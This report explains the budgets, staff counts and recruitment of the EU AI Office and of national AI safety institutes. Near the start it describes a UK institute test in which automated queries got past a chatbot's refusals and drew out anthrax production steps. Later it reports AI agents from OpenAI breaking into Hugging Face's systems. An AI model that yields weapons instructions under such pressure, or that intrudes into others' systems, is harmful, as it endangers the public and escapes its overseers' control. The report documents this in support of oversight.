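# Budgets and staffing of the EU AI Office and the AI safety institutes of Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore and France

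## What the bodies are and how their money and staff are counted

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies, tests or writes guidance on the risks of advanced AI, usually without power to regulate. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Between January 2024 and January 2025, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and France each set up a body or gave the task to an existing organisation. These six bodies differ widely in budget, staff and legal position, and their governments count money and staff differently.

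Much of the work consists of evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes one at the UK AI Security Institute, where four specialists tried to make a chatbot explain how to produce anthrax. The chatbot refused direct requests, but the team then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions, and it eventually gave them a list of materials and equipment with step-by-step instructions. Such tests require engineers who could earn far more at AI companies, experts in the dangerous subject matter, computing power, and access to the models, preferably before their release.

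### Origins and legal position

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced the UK institute at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the United States launched its own initiative there. Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, gave the instruction to set up an institute in December 2023, and it opened in February 2024, according to the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening it. At another summit, in Seoul in May 2024, South Korea announced plans for an institute, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched what became the International Network, a group of ten such bodies. Some governments joined before they had an institute. CSIS, a Washington think tank, listed France, Kenya and Australia among the members in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) and took their inclusion as a sign that more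 institutes would come. France named its institute in January 2025.

| Body | Founded | Host | Legal form | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission | Part of the Commission | Regulates; also tests, commissions research and coordinates |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Unit within a government agency | Writes guidance, develops tests, coordinates |
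| Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Existing university research centre with an added national role | Researches and tests |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a federal ministry | Unit within the ministry | Funds research, tests, coordinates |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Unit within a public research institute | Researches and tests |
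| INESIA (France) | January 2025 | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, jointly with the economy ministry | Grouping of existing public bodies, without legal personality | Coordinates the testing and research of its members |

The EU AI Office differs from the other bodies in having an enforcement role. The Commission created it by a decision of 24 January 2024, and OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, describes it as the sole supervisor of companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with power to fine them. The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can perform many different tasks and go into many different products. When CSIS compared the stated functions of the International Network's members in autumn 2024, it found a large overlap in research, testing and guidance, but only the European Union had the job of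 investigating breaches of the law.

Japan's Cabinet Office instead classifies the bodies by method. In its classification, Britain and the United States build the capacity to test models inside government, the EU and France work through law and market rules, and Singapore, Canada and South Korea rely on open-source tools and the research community. Government laboratories are likely to spend money on salaries and computing, while bodies that rely on universities for much of their work are likely to spend it on grants and contracts. The classification fits France poorly because INESIA does not enforce any rules.

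### Budgets

This report gives sums in local currency, followed by US dollars in brackets. It converts the pound at $1.34, the rate behind the figures in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (25 October 2026), and the yen at 150 to the dollar, a round rate that Japan's Cabinet Office used in April 2026. It converts the euro at $1.18, from Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (autumn 2025), and the Canadian dollar at US$0.72, from the CSIS paper of autumn 2024. For sums in South Korean won and Singapore dollars, it gives the rate and date where they first appear. Because the rates come from different dates, the dollar figures are useful for judging size but not for fine comparison.

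Governments announce money for these bodies in several forms. A multi-year envelope is a total for several years. An annual appropriation is the sum a parliament votes for a single financial year. A supplementary budget adds to the regular annual budget; it is common in Japan and is not guaranteed to recur. An institute inside a larger organisation may also draw on its host's general grant, and the host may then publish a figure only for the whole organisation.

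Reading Canada's multi-year pledge as an annual budget overstates its yearly funding fivefold. In April 2024 the government pledged C$50 million (US$36 million) for an institute. The money covers five years, so it averages C$10 million (US$7.2 million) a year. That autumn, CSIS listed the full pledge beside annual budgets of around $10 million elsewhere, noting that the funding period was unspecified.

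Spending in any one year can also differ from the average. A new organisation usually spends less at first because it has to hire people before it can pay them. In an invented example, a C$50 million budget might be spent over five years as C$4 million, C$8 million, C$11 million, C$13 million and C$14 million, which puts the first year at less than half the C$10 million average. Governments also move money between years. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the institute's parent department, warned that its published research budgets up to 2030 were a guide and might not match its spending, since it might carry money over from delayed projects or take it away from weak ones (DSIT, 2025).

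Official comparisons can mix these forms too. In April 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office compared the funding of three institutes, listing ¥380 million ($2.5 million) for Japan, £100 million ($134 million) for Britain and $10 million for the United States. The Japanese figure comes from one supplementary budget, for fiscal 2024, the British figure is start-up funding, and the American figure is the budget for 2024 alone. Britain appears to outspend Japan by more than fifty to one, but CSIS, citing its own sources, put the British budget in autumn 2024 at about £50 million ($67 million) a year, which halves that ratio. The Cabinet Office used the table to argue that Japan had far less money than Britain or the United States, and the lower British figure still clearly supports the comparison with Britain.

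Some resources do not appear in an institute's budget. Britain's AI Security Institute lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion ($2.0 billion) of computing capacity in national programmes separately from its annual funding. An institute that had to rent that capacity would report a larger budget for the same work. Grants, by contrast, make an institute look larger than it is, because they pay for people outside its staff. The British institute can mobilise more than £15 million ($20 million) for outside research teams.

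### Staff

Headcount is the number of people attached to a body, however much time they give it. Full-time equivalents measure working time, so two half-time people count as one. The two measures differ widely where many people hold a second job elsewhere. Japan's Cabinet Office reported 31 staff for the Japanese institute, a headcount that includes people with concurrent posts at its host agency or at RIKEN, a national research institute. The plan does not give their hours. If 20 of the 31 gave half their time (again an invented number) and the rest worked full time, the institute would have the equivalent of 21 full-time staff.

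A secondee is a person on loan from another ministry, agency or institute, which often keeps paying the salary. A secondee adds one to the borrower's headcount but may add nothing to its budget, so dividing the budget by the headcount can give a misleadingly low cost per employee. Secondees return to their home organisation, usually after a year or two, and take what they have learned with them.

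Published staff totals may include people whom a body has yet to hire. Transformer reported in autumn 2025 that the EU AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of that year, so the total of about 160 was a target.

Staff counts also depend on whom they include. The EU AI Office promotes innovation and carries out the AI Act as well as working on safety. Its safety unit, the part most like an AI safety institute, is much smaller than the whole office, and CSIS expected it to have about 50 people. Japan's 31 should be compared with the unit if the comparison concerns only testing, and with the whole office if it concerns everything the office does. Counts also differ depending on whether they cover only technical staff, who build and run evaluations, or all employees, including policy, legal and administrative staff.

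### The British yardstick

Other governments tend to measure themselves against the UK AI Security Institute, which opened as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. In March 2026 a British minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, told the House of Lords that other countries had modelled similar institutes on it (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Japan's record supports her claim, though she was speaking for the government that created the institute. In December 2025 a committee of Japan's ruling Liberal Democratic Party urged the government to use the British institute as its benchmark, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for a staff of 200, on a par with Britain.

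The British institute began with £100 million ($134 million). Transformer reported that it had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. Japan's Cabinet Office put the British total lower, at about 200 or more as of September 2025, with 90 specialists and a goal of 300. Japan's own target of 200 therefore matches the Cabinet Office's count for Britain but is a fifth below Transformer's.

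The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy, operations and strategy teams. DSIT's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26*, published in July 2026, also reports that the institute grew to over 100 technical staff. The New York Times wrote in May 2026 that the institute had roughly 100 employees, which would suggest it had shrunk, but that figure probably counts only technical staff. If so, the technical staff grew from about 90 to more than 100 in roughly a year. The total of about 250 dates from August 2025 and is not a reliable count for late 2026.

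In October 2025 DSIT put the AI Security Institute's budget at £66 million ($88 million) for the financial year 2025/26 and planned £60 million ($80 million) for each of the next four years, or £240 million ($322 million) over the four years. DSIT described this as enough to maintain current operations, though inflation would reduce what a flat £60 million buys. In June 2026 the institute was still advertising £66 million per financial year, although the planned budget for that year was £60 million. The New York Times gave a much larger figure, £360 million ($482 million), without saying what period it covered. DSIT's figures for the five years from April 2025 add up to £306 million ($410 million), so the newspaper's total presumably covers other years or other items.

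The plan changed on 24 October, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million ($161 million) for the institute to test new systems and develop technical standards. The announcement does not specify a period for the money. If the institute received it evenly over three years, its planned budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million a year; if it received everything in one year, that year's budget would triple. For late 2026, it is safest to state the budget as a planned base of £60 million a year plus £120 million over an unknown period.

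The institute's place in government is also changing. In July 2026 Computer Weekly reported that Andy Burnham's new government had decided to disband DSIT and set up a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that the reorganisation would take twelve months and asked for assurances that the institute would keep its momentum. The Treasury's October announcement at least confirms that the government intends to keep funding the institute.

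Britain's institute is also an unusual model. CSIS called it an outlier in autumn 2024, when the more established institutes employed some 20 to 30 people. Staff below its senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 ($194,000) a year, according to The New York Times, and many still took large pay cuts to join. A government that matched the British headcount on ordinary civil-service salaries would spend less, but might well not attract the same people.

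The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had a budget of about $10 million for that year. Japan's Cabinet Office puts the center's staff at about 30, but that figure dates from 2024.

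## The EU AI Office: its budget and how it recruits

The EU AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the European Commission's directorate-general for digital policy. Under Article 8 of the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), its permanent officials come from DG CONNECT's existing staff. The administrative part of the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's spending programme for digital technology, pays for external staff, most of them contract agents (EU employees on a contract rather than in a permanent civil-service post). The same programme's funds for artificial intelligence cover operating costs. Because the money comes from three sources, no single line of the EU budget shows the Office's total cost.

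### The plan for 100 staff

In its original proposal for the AI Act, the Commission left the work to national authorities and estimated that 10 staff would be needed at EU level, including those at the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions. In December 2023 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a law that gave the Commission many more tasks. The Commission then raised its estimate to 100 people from 2025, with 20 in permanent posts and 80 as external staff, according to its *Draft amending budget No 1 to the general budget for 2024* (2024).

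The Commission had difficulty funding these staff. EU spending follows a seven-year plan, the multiannual financial framework, and the Commission had based the administrative part of the 2021–2027 plan on "stable staffing", so staff for new tasks had to be moved from existing ones. The Commission was willing to move 10 people and later committed to finding the 20 officials this way. It argued that moving 100 would jeopardise other critical work, and the administrative budget had no room for new recruits. It therefore proposed to pay the external staff from the Digital Europe programme.

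The European Commission asked to change the "budget remarks", the notes that set out what a budget line may pay for, so that it could recruit staff and pay them from Digital Europe's line for support expenditure. It asked for no extra money, so the salaries left less for the programme's other uses. The total for the part of the budget that contains the programme stayed at €21.5 billion ($25.4 billion).

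Kroet reported from the minutes of a meeting between the Commission and national governments in *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*, published by Euronews at the start of February 2024. Denmark, Finland and Sweden were among the governments that asked how the Commission would redistribute the programme's money, which was meant for projects in fields such as cybersecurity and supercomputing. They also wanted assurance that the Office would have enough staff. These requests were hard to satisfy together because more staff meant less money for projects. The Commission replied that the seven-year plan had not provided for additional financing. France was concerned about the timetable because negotiators had not yet settled the text of the law. DG CONNECT was also recruiting at the time for a planned team of more than 100 full-time staff to work on online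 platforms.

The European Parliament (2024) welcomed the draft amending budget, most of which concerned Ukraine and other matters. But in an amendment recorded in Parltrack's *Activities of Rasmus ANDRESEN related to 2024/0056(BUD)*, Rasmus Andresen, a Green member, called the arrangement for the Office a "workaround solution" that was necessary only because the administrative budget was too small. The change appears in the European Commission's *Amending budget No 1/2024* (2024), dated 5 June 2024.

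### What the €46.5 million covers

Commentators most often put the Office's budget at €46.5 million ($55 million). The figure appears in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a briefing by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. The Centre calls the sum both "setup funding" and the "initial budget", and says the Commission reallocated it from existing budgets. It does not say which years the money covers or whether it includes salaries, and it cites no budget document. Transformer later took the figure from the Centre, so its article is not independent confirmation.

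By a rough calculation, the €46.5 million would cover nearly all of four years' costs for the 80 external staff and 20 officials in the original plan. In a cost estimate of November 2025, the Commission budgeted about €101,000 ($119,000) a year for each external staff member of the Office and €188,000 ($222,000) for each official. At those rates, the planned staff would cost about €11.9 million ($14.0 million) a year. The €46.5 million comes to €11.6 million ($13.7 million) a year if it is spread over 2024 to 2027, the period covered by the revised cost estimate for the AI Act that the Commission sent to the Parliament and the Council in January 2024.

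The two amounts are close enough to suggest, but not prove, that the €46.5 million is a four-year total that includes salaries. The Commission did not expect to have all 100 people until 2025, so four years of pay should come to less than four times the full annual cost, and the external staff and the officials are paid from different parts of the budget. The €46.5 million may also include computer systems, which the Commission had said Digital Europe would finance. It is safest to treat the figure as initial funding for an unstated period, not as an annual budget.

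Transformer compared the sum with the British institute's initial £100 million, which is more than twice as much. Both sums were start-up funding, but the Office's had to cover enforcement and industrial policy as well as testing.

### Staff numbers since 2024

On 29 May 2024 the Commission announced that the Office would employ more than 140 people when it began work on 16 June, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Four months earlier, the Commission had planned for 100. It probably counted different staff each time. The 100 were the people it needed for the AI Act, whereas the new Office also took in work on AI research and industrial policy, for which DG CONNECT already had staff.

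The Office took much longer than a few weeks to reach 140 staff. By autumn 2025 it had more than 125. The next official figure was more than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave it in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, as Pisonero Hernández reported in June 2026 in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

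| Date | Whole Office | Safety unit | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 100 | – | Commission's estimate of its needs from 2025 |
| May 2024 | More than 140 | – | Target for June 2024 |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | – | Staff in post |
| End of 2025 | About 160 | – | Target |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | Over 40 | Staff in post, in the Commission's reply |
| 28 July 2026 | – | 36 | Staff in post, in a press report |
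| 31 July 2026 | 38 more | – | Announced expansion |
| September 2026 | – | About 40 | Staff in post, in a press report |

Between autumn 2025 and June 2026, the Office therefore grew by roughly 15 people, less than half the 35 it had planned to add by the end of 2025. Both totals are imprecise because they are given as "more than" a number, and some recruits may have replaced people who left. Even so, the Office probably still had fewer than 160 staff in June 2026. The European Commission's web page for the Office, *European AI Office*, still gave the older figure of more than 125 staff in May 2026.

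The expansion came two days before the Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect. In *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*, an Associated Press report of 31 July, McNeil (2026) wrote that the EU was adding 38 people to the Office to monitor AI companies. Adding them to the June figure gives an estimated total of about 180 once all 38 are at work. McNeil gave no new total and did not specify how many had already started.

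### The 53 posts in the Digital Omnibus

The number 38 had appeared eight months earlier, when the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) on 19 November 2025. This set of amendments to the AI Act would simplify some rules and give the Office new tasks. In the financial statement that comes with EU bills affecting the budget, the Commission estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time equivalents, of which the Office could supply 15 from its existing staff and 38 would be new.

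| Type of staff | Moved from other work in the Office | Additional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Contract agents and secondees | 10 | 38 | 48 |
| Total | 15 | 38 | 53 |

The 15 who move do not change the size of the Office, so assigning 53 people to the new tasks adds 38 to its staff. McNeil did not link the July 2026 announcement to the Omnibus, but the two are very likely connected. The numbers are identical, negotiators had reached a political agreement on the Omnibus on 7 May 2026, and the Commission had budgeted for six months of the external staff's pay in 2026, which fits a mid-year start.

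The new posts came with a wider remit. Under the Omnibus, the Office takes over from national authorities the supervision of AI systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. From 2028 it is to run an EU-level "sandbox", where companies can develop and test AI products under supervision before selling them. The European Commission wrote that the Office's current staff were sufficient only for its existing scope of supervision. The 38 new staff will therefore deal largely with products and services, and not all of them will be extra evaluators of advanced models.

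The statement also shows that the Office had few staff to spare. The Commission thought it could release five contract agents with legal and procedural expertise and five officials for the new enforcement work. Three more contract agents would set up the sandbox, which did not have to open until 2028, and two people would manage computer systems for tasks such as handling cases and registering AI systems. All other staff were already working on the existing parts of the AI Act.

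The Commission estimated that the new tasks would cost €4.1 million ($4.8 million) in 2026, €7.7 million ($9.1 million) in 2027 and about €8.2 million ($9.7 million) a year from 2028. The 2027 figure includes €4.9 million ($5.7 million) for the 48 contract agents and secondees. Ten of those 48 already work at the Office, so the other 38 would cost about €3.8 million ($4.5 million) a year at the average rate. The rest of the 2027 money covers the five officials, other administrative costs and €500,000 ($590,000) of operating expenditure that the Commission had already earmarked for the Office.

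The Commission planned to fund this expansion without adding new money to the EU budget. For 2026 it planned to shift funds within Digital Europe's administrative allowance. For 2027 it planned to take €6.3 million ($7.4 million) from the programme's budget line for artificial intelligence, which also covers the Office's operating costs. Denmark, Finland and Sweden had questioned the same arrangement in 2024. The present seven-year plan ends in 2027, and funding for the posts will then depend on its successor.

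### How many people work on advanced models

The Office began with five units. In May 2024, Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence* listed their fields as uniform regulation across Europe, security and systemic risks, support for research and development, AI in the service of society, and coordination of innovation policy. By May 2026 the Commission had added a sixth unit, for AI in health and life science. The Office also has a lead scientific adviser and an adviser for international affairs.

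Only the safety unit concentrates on the risks of the most advanced models. Virkkunen said it has over 40 of the Office's more than 140 staff, and that most of them have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The other 100 or so are divided among the remaining five units and the advisers. The regulation and compliance unit contributes to investigations and sanctions, so some of its staff also deal with the companies that build these models. The other four units work on research, innovation and the use of AI. Neither Virkkunen's reply nor the Office's web page gives staff numbers for any of these five units, so it is unclear how many people work on research funding, innovation policy or legal enforcement.

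Press counts of the safety unit are slightly lower than the Commission's. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 people on 28 July 2026, about a month after Virkkunen's answer became public. A few departures or the exclusion of administrative staff could explain the gap. The New York Times reported about 40 in late September, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. All of these counts are below the 50 people that CSIS expected in 2024. The September figure also doesn't indicate that the July expansion had enlarged the unit, which fits the purpose of the Omnibus posts.

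### How the Office recruits

The Commission needs both a post and the money for it before it can make a job offer. It has relied on transfers from elsewhere in the institution for permanent officials, and it hires newcomers mainly as contract agents. For the Omnibus tasks, it planned 43 contract agents, five officials and five secondees from national administrations.

Candidates apply for policy, technical, legal and administrative jobs through an expression-of-interest form on the Office's web page, and the Commission does not accept applications by email. It has also recruited technical staff in batches, with two rounds in March and July 2024 that produced 27 "technology specialists". Selection takes several months. Risto Uuk, head of EU policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that some candidates took other jobs while they waited.

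The AI Office pays its recruits on the EU's salary scales. Job advertisements in 2025 offered $55,000 to $120,000 (about €47,000 to €102,000), and EU employees pay little tax on their salaries. This compares well with most academic jobs, but technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, considered the salaries good compared with almost any other sector but uncompetitive for people with expertise in AI. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed the rigid scales, which leave managers little room to improve an offer.

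The British institute has more freedom. It pays above normal civil-service rates, and its maximum salary below senior level, £145,000, is about 60 per cent higher than the top of the range the EU advertised. The difference in take-home pay is smaller because EU staff have a tax advantage. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, told Transformer that the government had deliberately kept it clear of much of the usual bureaucracy.

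Commission staff must be EU citizens, which further narrows the pool of candidates. The British institute, by contrast, advertises that it can employ people of nearly all nationalities in many technical roles. The Office also faces pressure to balance the 27 EU nationalities among its staff. Baneth doubted that any formal rule requires this and thought it was more likely an unspoken political wish. Even an unwritten preference can slow selection if the best candidates come from countries that already have many people in the Office.

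Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the European think tank Interface, argued that few Europeans have the right skills, and that those who do often move to the United States or choose a European AI centre such as London, Paris or Amsterdam over Brussels. If so, higher salaries would help the Office compete for qualified candidates but would not solve its recruitment problem on their own.

The Office has nevertheless attracted some well-qualified people. The first member of the safety unit was Jan Brauner, a researcher from the University of Oxford and RAND, an American research organisation. Simon Möller came from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. But at least two people left the Office for the British institute in 2025, according to Transformer.

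### Vacant senior posts

Two of the Office's most important technical jobs, head of the AI safety unit and chief scientist, stood empty for more than a year. The Commission had filled neither when the Centre for Future Generations wrote its briefing in 2024, over 104 days after the Office's launch. The Centre contrasted this with the American institute, which had hired the researcher Paul Christiano as head of AI safety within 74 days. It counted from the date each body announced its senior leadership, and noted that the Office would look even slower if the count began when governments announced and funded the bodies.

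Applications for lead scientific adviser, who is to evaluate general-purpose models, closed in December 2024. Transformer reported in autumn 2025 that the Commission had still not appointed an adviser or a head of the safety unit. In May 2026, the Office's web page listed the unit and the adviser's post but did not name the unit's head or the adviser, so it does not show when the Commission made the appointments.

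### The dispute over staffing

Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat in the European Parliament, called in December 2024 for at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone. That was far more than the Commission had proposed, and it is still more than the staff of the whole Office, which is roughly 180 if all 38 new staff have arrived. Voss, who belongs to the same party as the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated his criticism in autumn 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Uuk, Voss complained that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology and that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he wanted.

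The closest thing to an official answer is Virkkunen's June 2026 reply to another member, Piotr Müller of Poland. After revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, Müller had asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Besides giving staff numbers, Virkkunen pointed to help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and to powers that from August would let the Office demand information and access to models. Pisonero Hernández reported no commitment to Voss's figure or any other target.

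The Commission cites outside help as part of its case for a smaller staff, and it has put out a tender worth about €9 million ($11 million) for technical support, according to Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels*. Contractors can build and run tests without going through the Commission's recruitment system, but the Office still needs its own staff who understand the results well enough to act on them.

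Other critics have asked for a larger team by a later date. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026), a short Czech news item, reported in September that eight think tanks and dozens of experts had called on the Commission to expand its capacity to 160 people by 2030. The number makes sense only for the team of 36 that Stan described, since the Office as a whole already had close to 160 people or more. The team working on advanced models would grow to more than four times its size.

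Three campaign groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to a November summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the signatories object that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to have the skill to check those declarations, for instance on the computing power a company used or the results of its evaluations. This argument is harder to dismiss than a bare staffing target because the signatories specify work that the staff would do.

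Most of these critics campaign for stricter AI safety policy and can be expected to ask for more resources for the Office. Uuk's employer is one such organisation, and it donates to the publisher of Transformer, as the magazine disclosed. But the official figures support the critics' complaint about slow recruitment, as they show the Office reaching its 2024 target of 140 staff about two years late.

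In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations doubted that a regulator inside the Commission could also do the work of an AI safety institute, and suggested that the AI Office might do better to concentrate on enforcing the law. A new scientific institution, perhaps modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, could then take over the study of risks. Research posts would no longer be subject to the constraints of a Commission department, but the EU would need to fund a second body, and the Office would still need enough experts to judge what the scientists told it.

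## What the EU AI Office's resources allow it to do

The AI Office has had its full powers over general-purpose AI models only since 2 August 2026. Companies' duties under the AI Act began a year earlier, but in that first year the Office could not punish a company that ignored them. Its enforcement record therefore covers four months, and most of its earlier output is guidance.

### Powers over models

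Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm such as cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction or an AI acting outside human control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

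The Office has increasingly severe powers under the Act. It can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Corrective measures can include taking a model off the EU market. McNeil reported that the Commission may also interview a company's staff during an investigation. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million ($18 million) or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the maximum for companies with turnover above €500 million ($590 million), which include the largest developers.

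Two of the Office's six units do most of this work. In July 2026, a Commission official said the regulation and compliance unit had 34 people and the AI safety unit had 38 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Soares also reported that the 38 extra posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget procedure, but McNeil wrote a day later that the EU was already adding them. Some or all of the new staff may therefore not arrive until 2027.

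### Products under the Office's supervision

The Office also supervises some products built on these models, which the Act calls AI systems. The original Act gave it powers over systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The Digital Omnibus on AI made the Office the sole supervisor of these systems and extended its supervision to systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, records that the Parliament passed the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted it on 29 June. The changes to the Office's role applied from 2 August.

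Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, notes that a system and its model may also come from two companies in the same group. ChatGPT falls under the Office's supervision for two reasons: OpenAI makes the model, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine.

For these products the Office enforces the Act's bans on harmful practices and its transparency rules, which require companies to tell chatbot users that they are dealing with AI and to label deepfakes. The banned practices have included generating non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission used the Digital Services Act, an older law on online platforms, to open an investigation into such images from X's chatbot Grok in January 2026, so the case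 does not count as AI Act enforcement by the Office.

National authorities supervise most other AI systems. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their single contact point was, according to a European Parliament briefing.

### What the €9.08 million tender buys

The Office buys some of the expertise it lacks. Its largest known purchase of this kind is a tender called "Technical Assistance for AI Safety", which the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* valued at €9,080,000 ($10.7 million) in 2025. *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) gives the value of each of the tender's six lots. These amounts are from the bidding stage, and the signed contracts may be worth less.

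| Lot | Subject | Value | Lead contractor | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million ($2.1 million) | FAR.AI | Three years |
| 2 | Cyber offence | €2.0 million ($2.4 million) | Not identified | Not identified |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.8 million ($2.1 million) | Not identified | Not identified |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million ($1.4 million) | Not identified; FAR.AI is a subcontractor | Not identified |
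| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination and threats to free speech | €1.2 million ($1.4 million) | Technopolis Group | January 2026 to end of 2028 |
| 6 | Software and methods for testing AI agents | €1.08 million ($1.3 million) | Not identified | Not identified |

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice sets similar tasks for the first five lots. The contractor first holds workshops with the Office to work out how a model could contribute to a particular harm. The workshops produce a risk model, a set of scenarios and thresholds for judging test results. In biology, for example, a scenario might follow an untrained person through the steps of producing a pathogen and identify where a chatbot's advice would matter most.

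The contractor then adapts public tests to the risk model and builds new ones that only the Commission holds. Private tests are useful because a developer can train a model on published questions, deliberately or not, and raise its score without making it less dangerous. The contractor also writes a standard procedure and a reporting template, and regularly briefs the Office on new models and incidents.

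For complex cases, the Office can order extra work, including red-teaming, in which specialists attack a model's safeguards, and uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help. Lot 6 covers software, support for cloud computing and methods for testing agents, all of which the other lots can share. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks by using other software.

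FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads lot 1 and described the arrangement in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). Its partners are SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on governance and risk modelling. Three subcontractors, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp, supply threat modelling, weapons expertise and evaluation engineering. The group is to build the tests and assess advanced models for the Office.

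SecureBio will fit its existing Virology Capabilities Test into the Commission's framework, write new tests where there are gaps and compare models' scores with those of human experts (SecureBio, 2026). It had already won a contract for biological evaluations from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so the EU is buying experience that the US government helped to fund.

The consultancy Technopolis Group won Lot 5. Its *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026) describes plans for risk models, monitoring, evaluations and a technical compliance toolkit. The group is working with the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult, Spark and academics from Leiden and Oxford. Technopolis had previously helped the Office prepare the Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

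SamuelK, who worked for a company that helps organisations bid for EU contracts, had complained that AI tenders usually went to the same consultants, who knew more about the paperwork than about AI, but Lot 1, at least, went to specialists.

The sums are small for three years' work. Lot 1 averages €600,000 ($710,000) a year, shared among six organisations. The Commission budgets roughly €101,000 for an external staff member, so the same money would employ about six people at the Office. If all six lots ran for three years at their full value, they would cost as much as about 30 such staff. That would add considerably to a safety unit of 38, though the contractors must also pay for software and experiments.

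### Codes, guidance and complaint channels

The Office's main product before August 2026 was the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. Thirteen appointed experts drafted it with around 1,000 participants, and it missed its deadline of 2 May 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

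The Code helps a small regulator because it turns broad duties into commitments that staff can check. For example, signatories agree to report cyber incidents and to reassess a model's risks after a serious one. A company that has not signed must show compliance in another way, which may take the Office longer to assess.

A separate code, on marking AI-generated content, had more than 180 signatories when the transparency rules took effect. The Office has also drafted a template for assessing how high-risk AI systems affect fundamental rights, with a notice explaining who must use it. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the duty to carry out these assessments begins in December 2027.

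The Office also runs three channels through which outsiders can report violations:

- a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a provider, including employees, contractors and shareholders, which Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, dates to the end of November 2025
- a complaint tool for any person or organisation, limited to AI systems that the Office supervises directly
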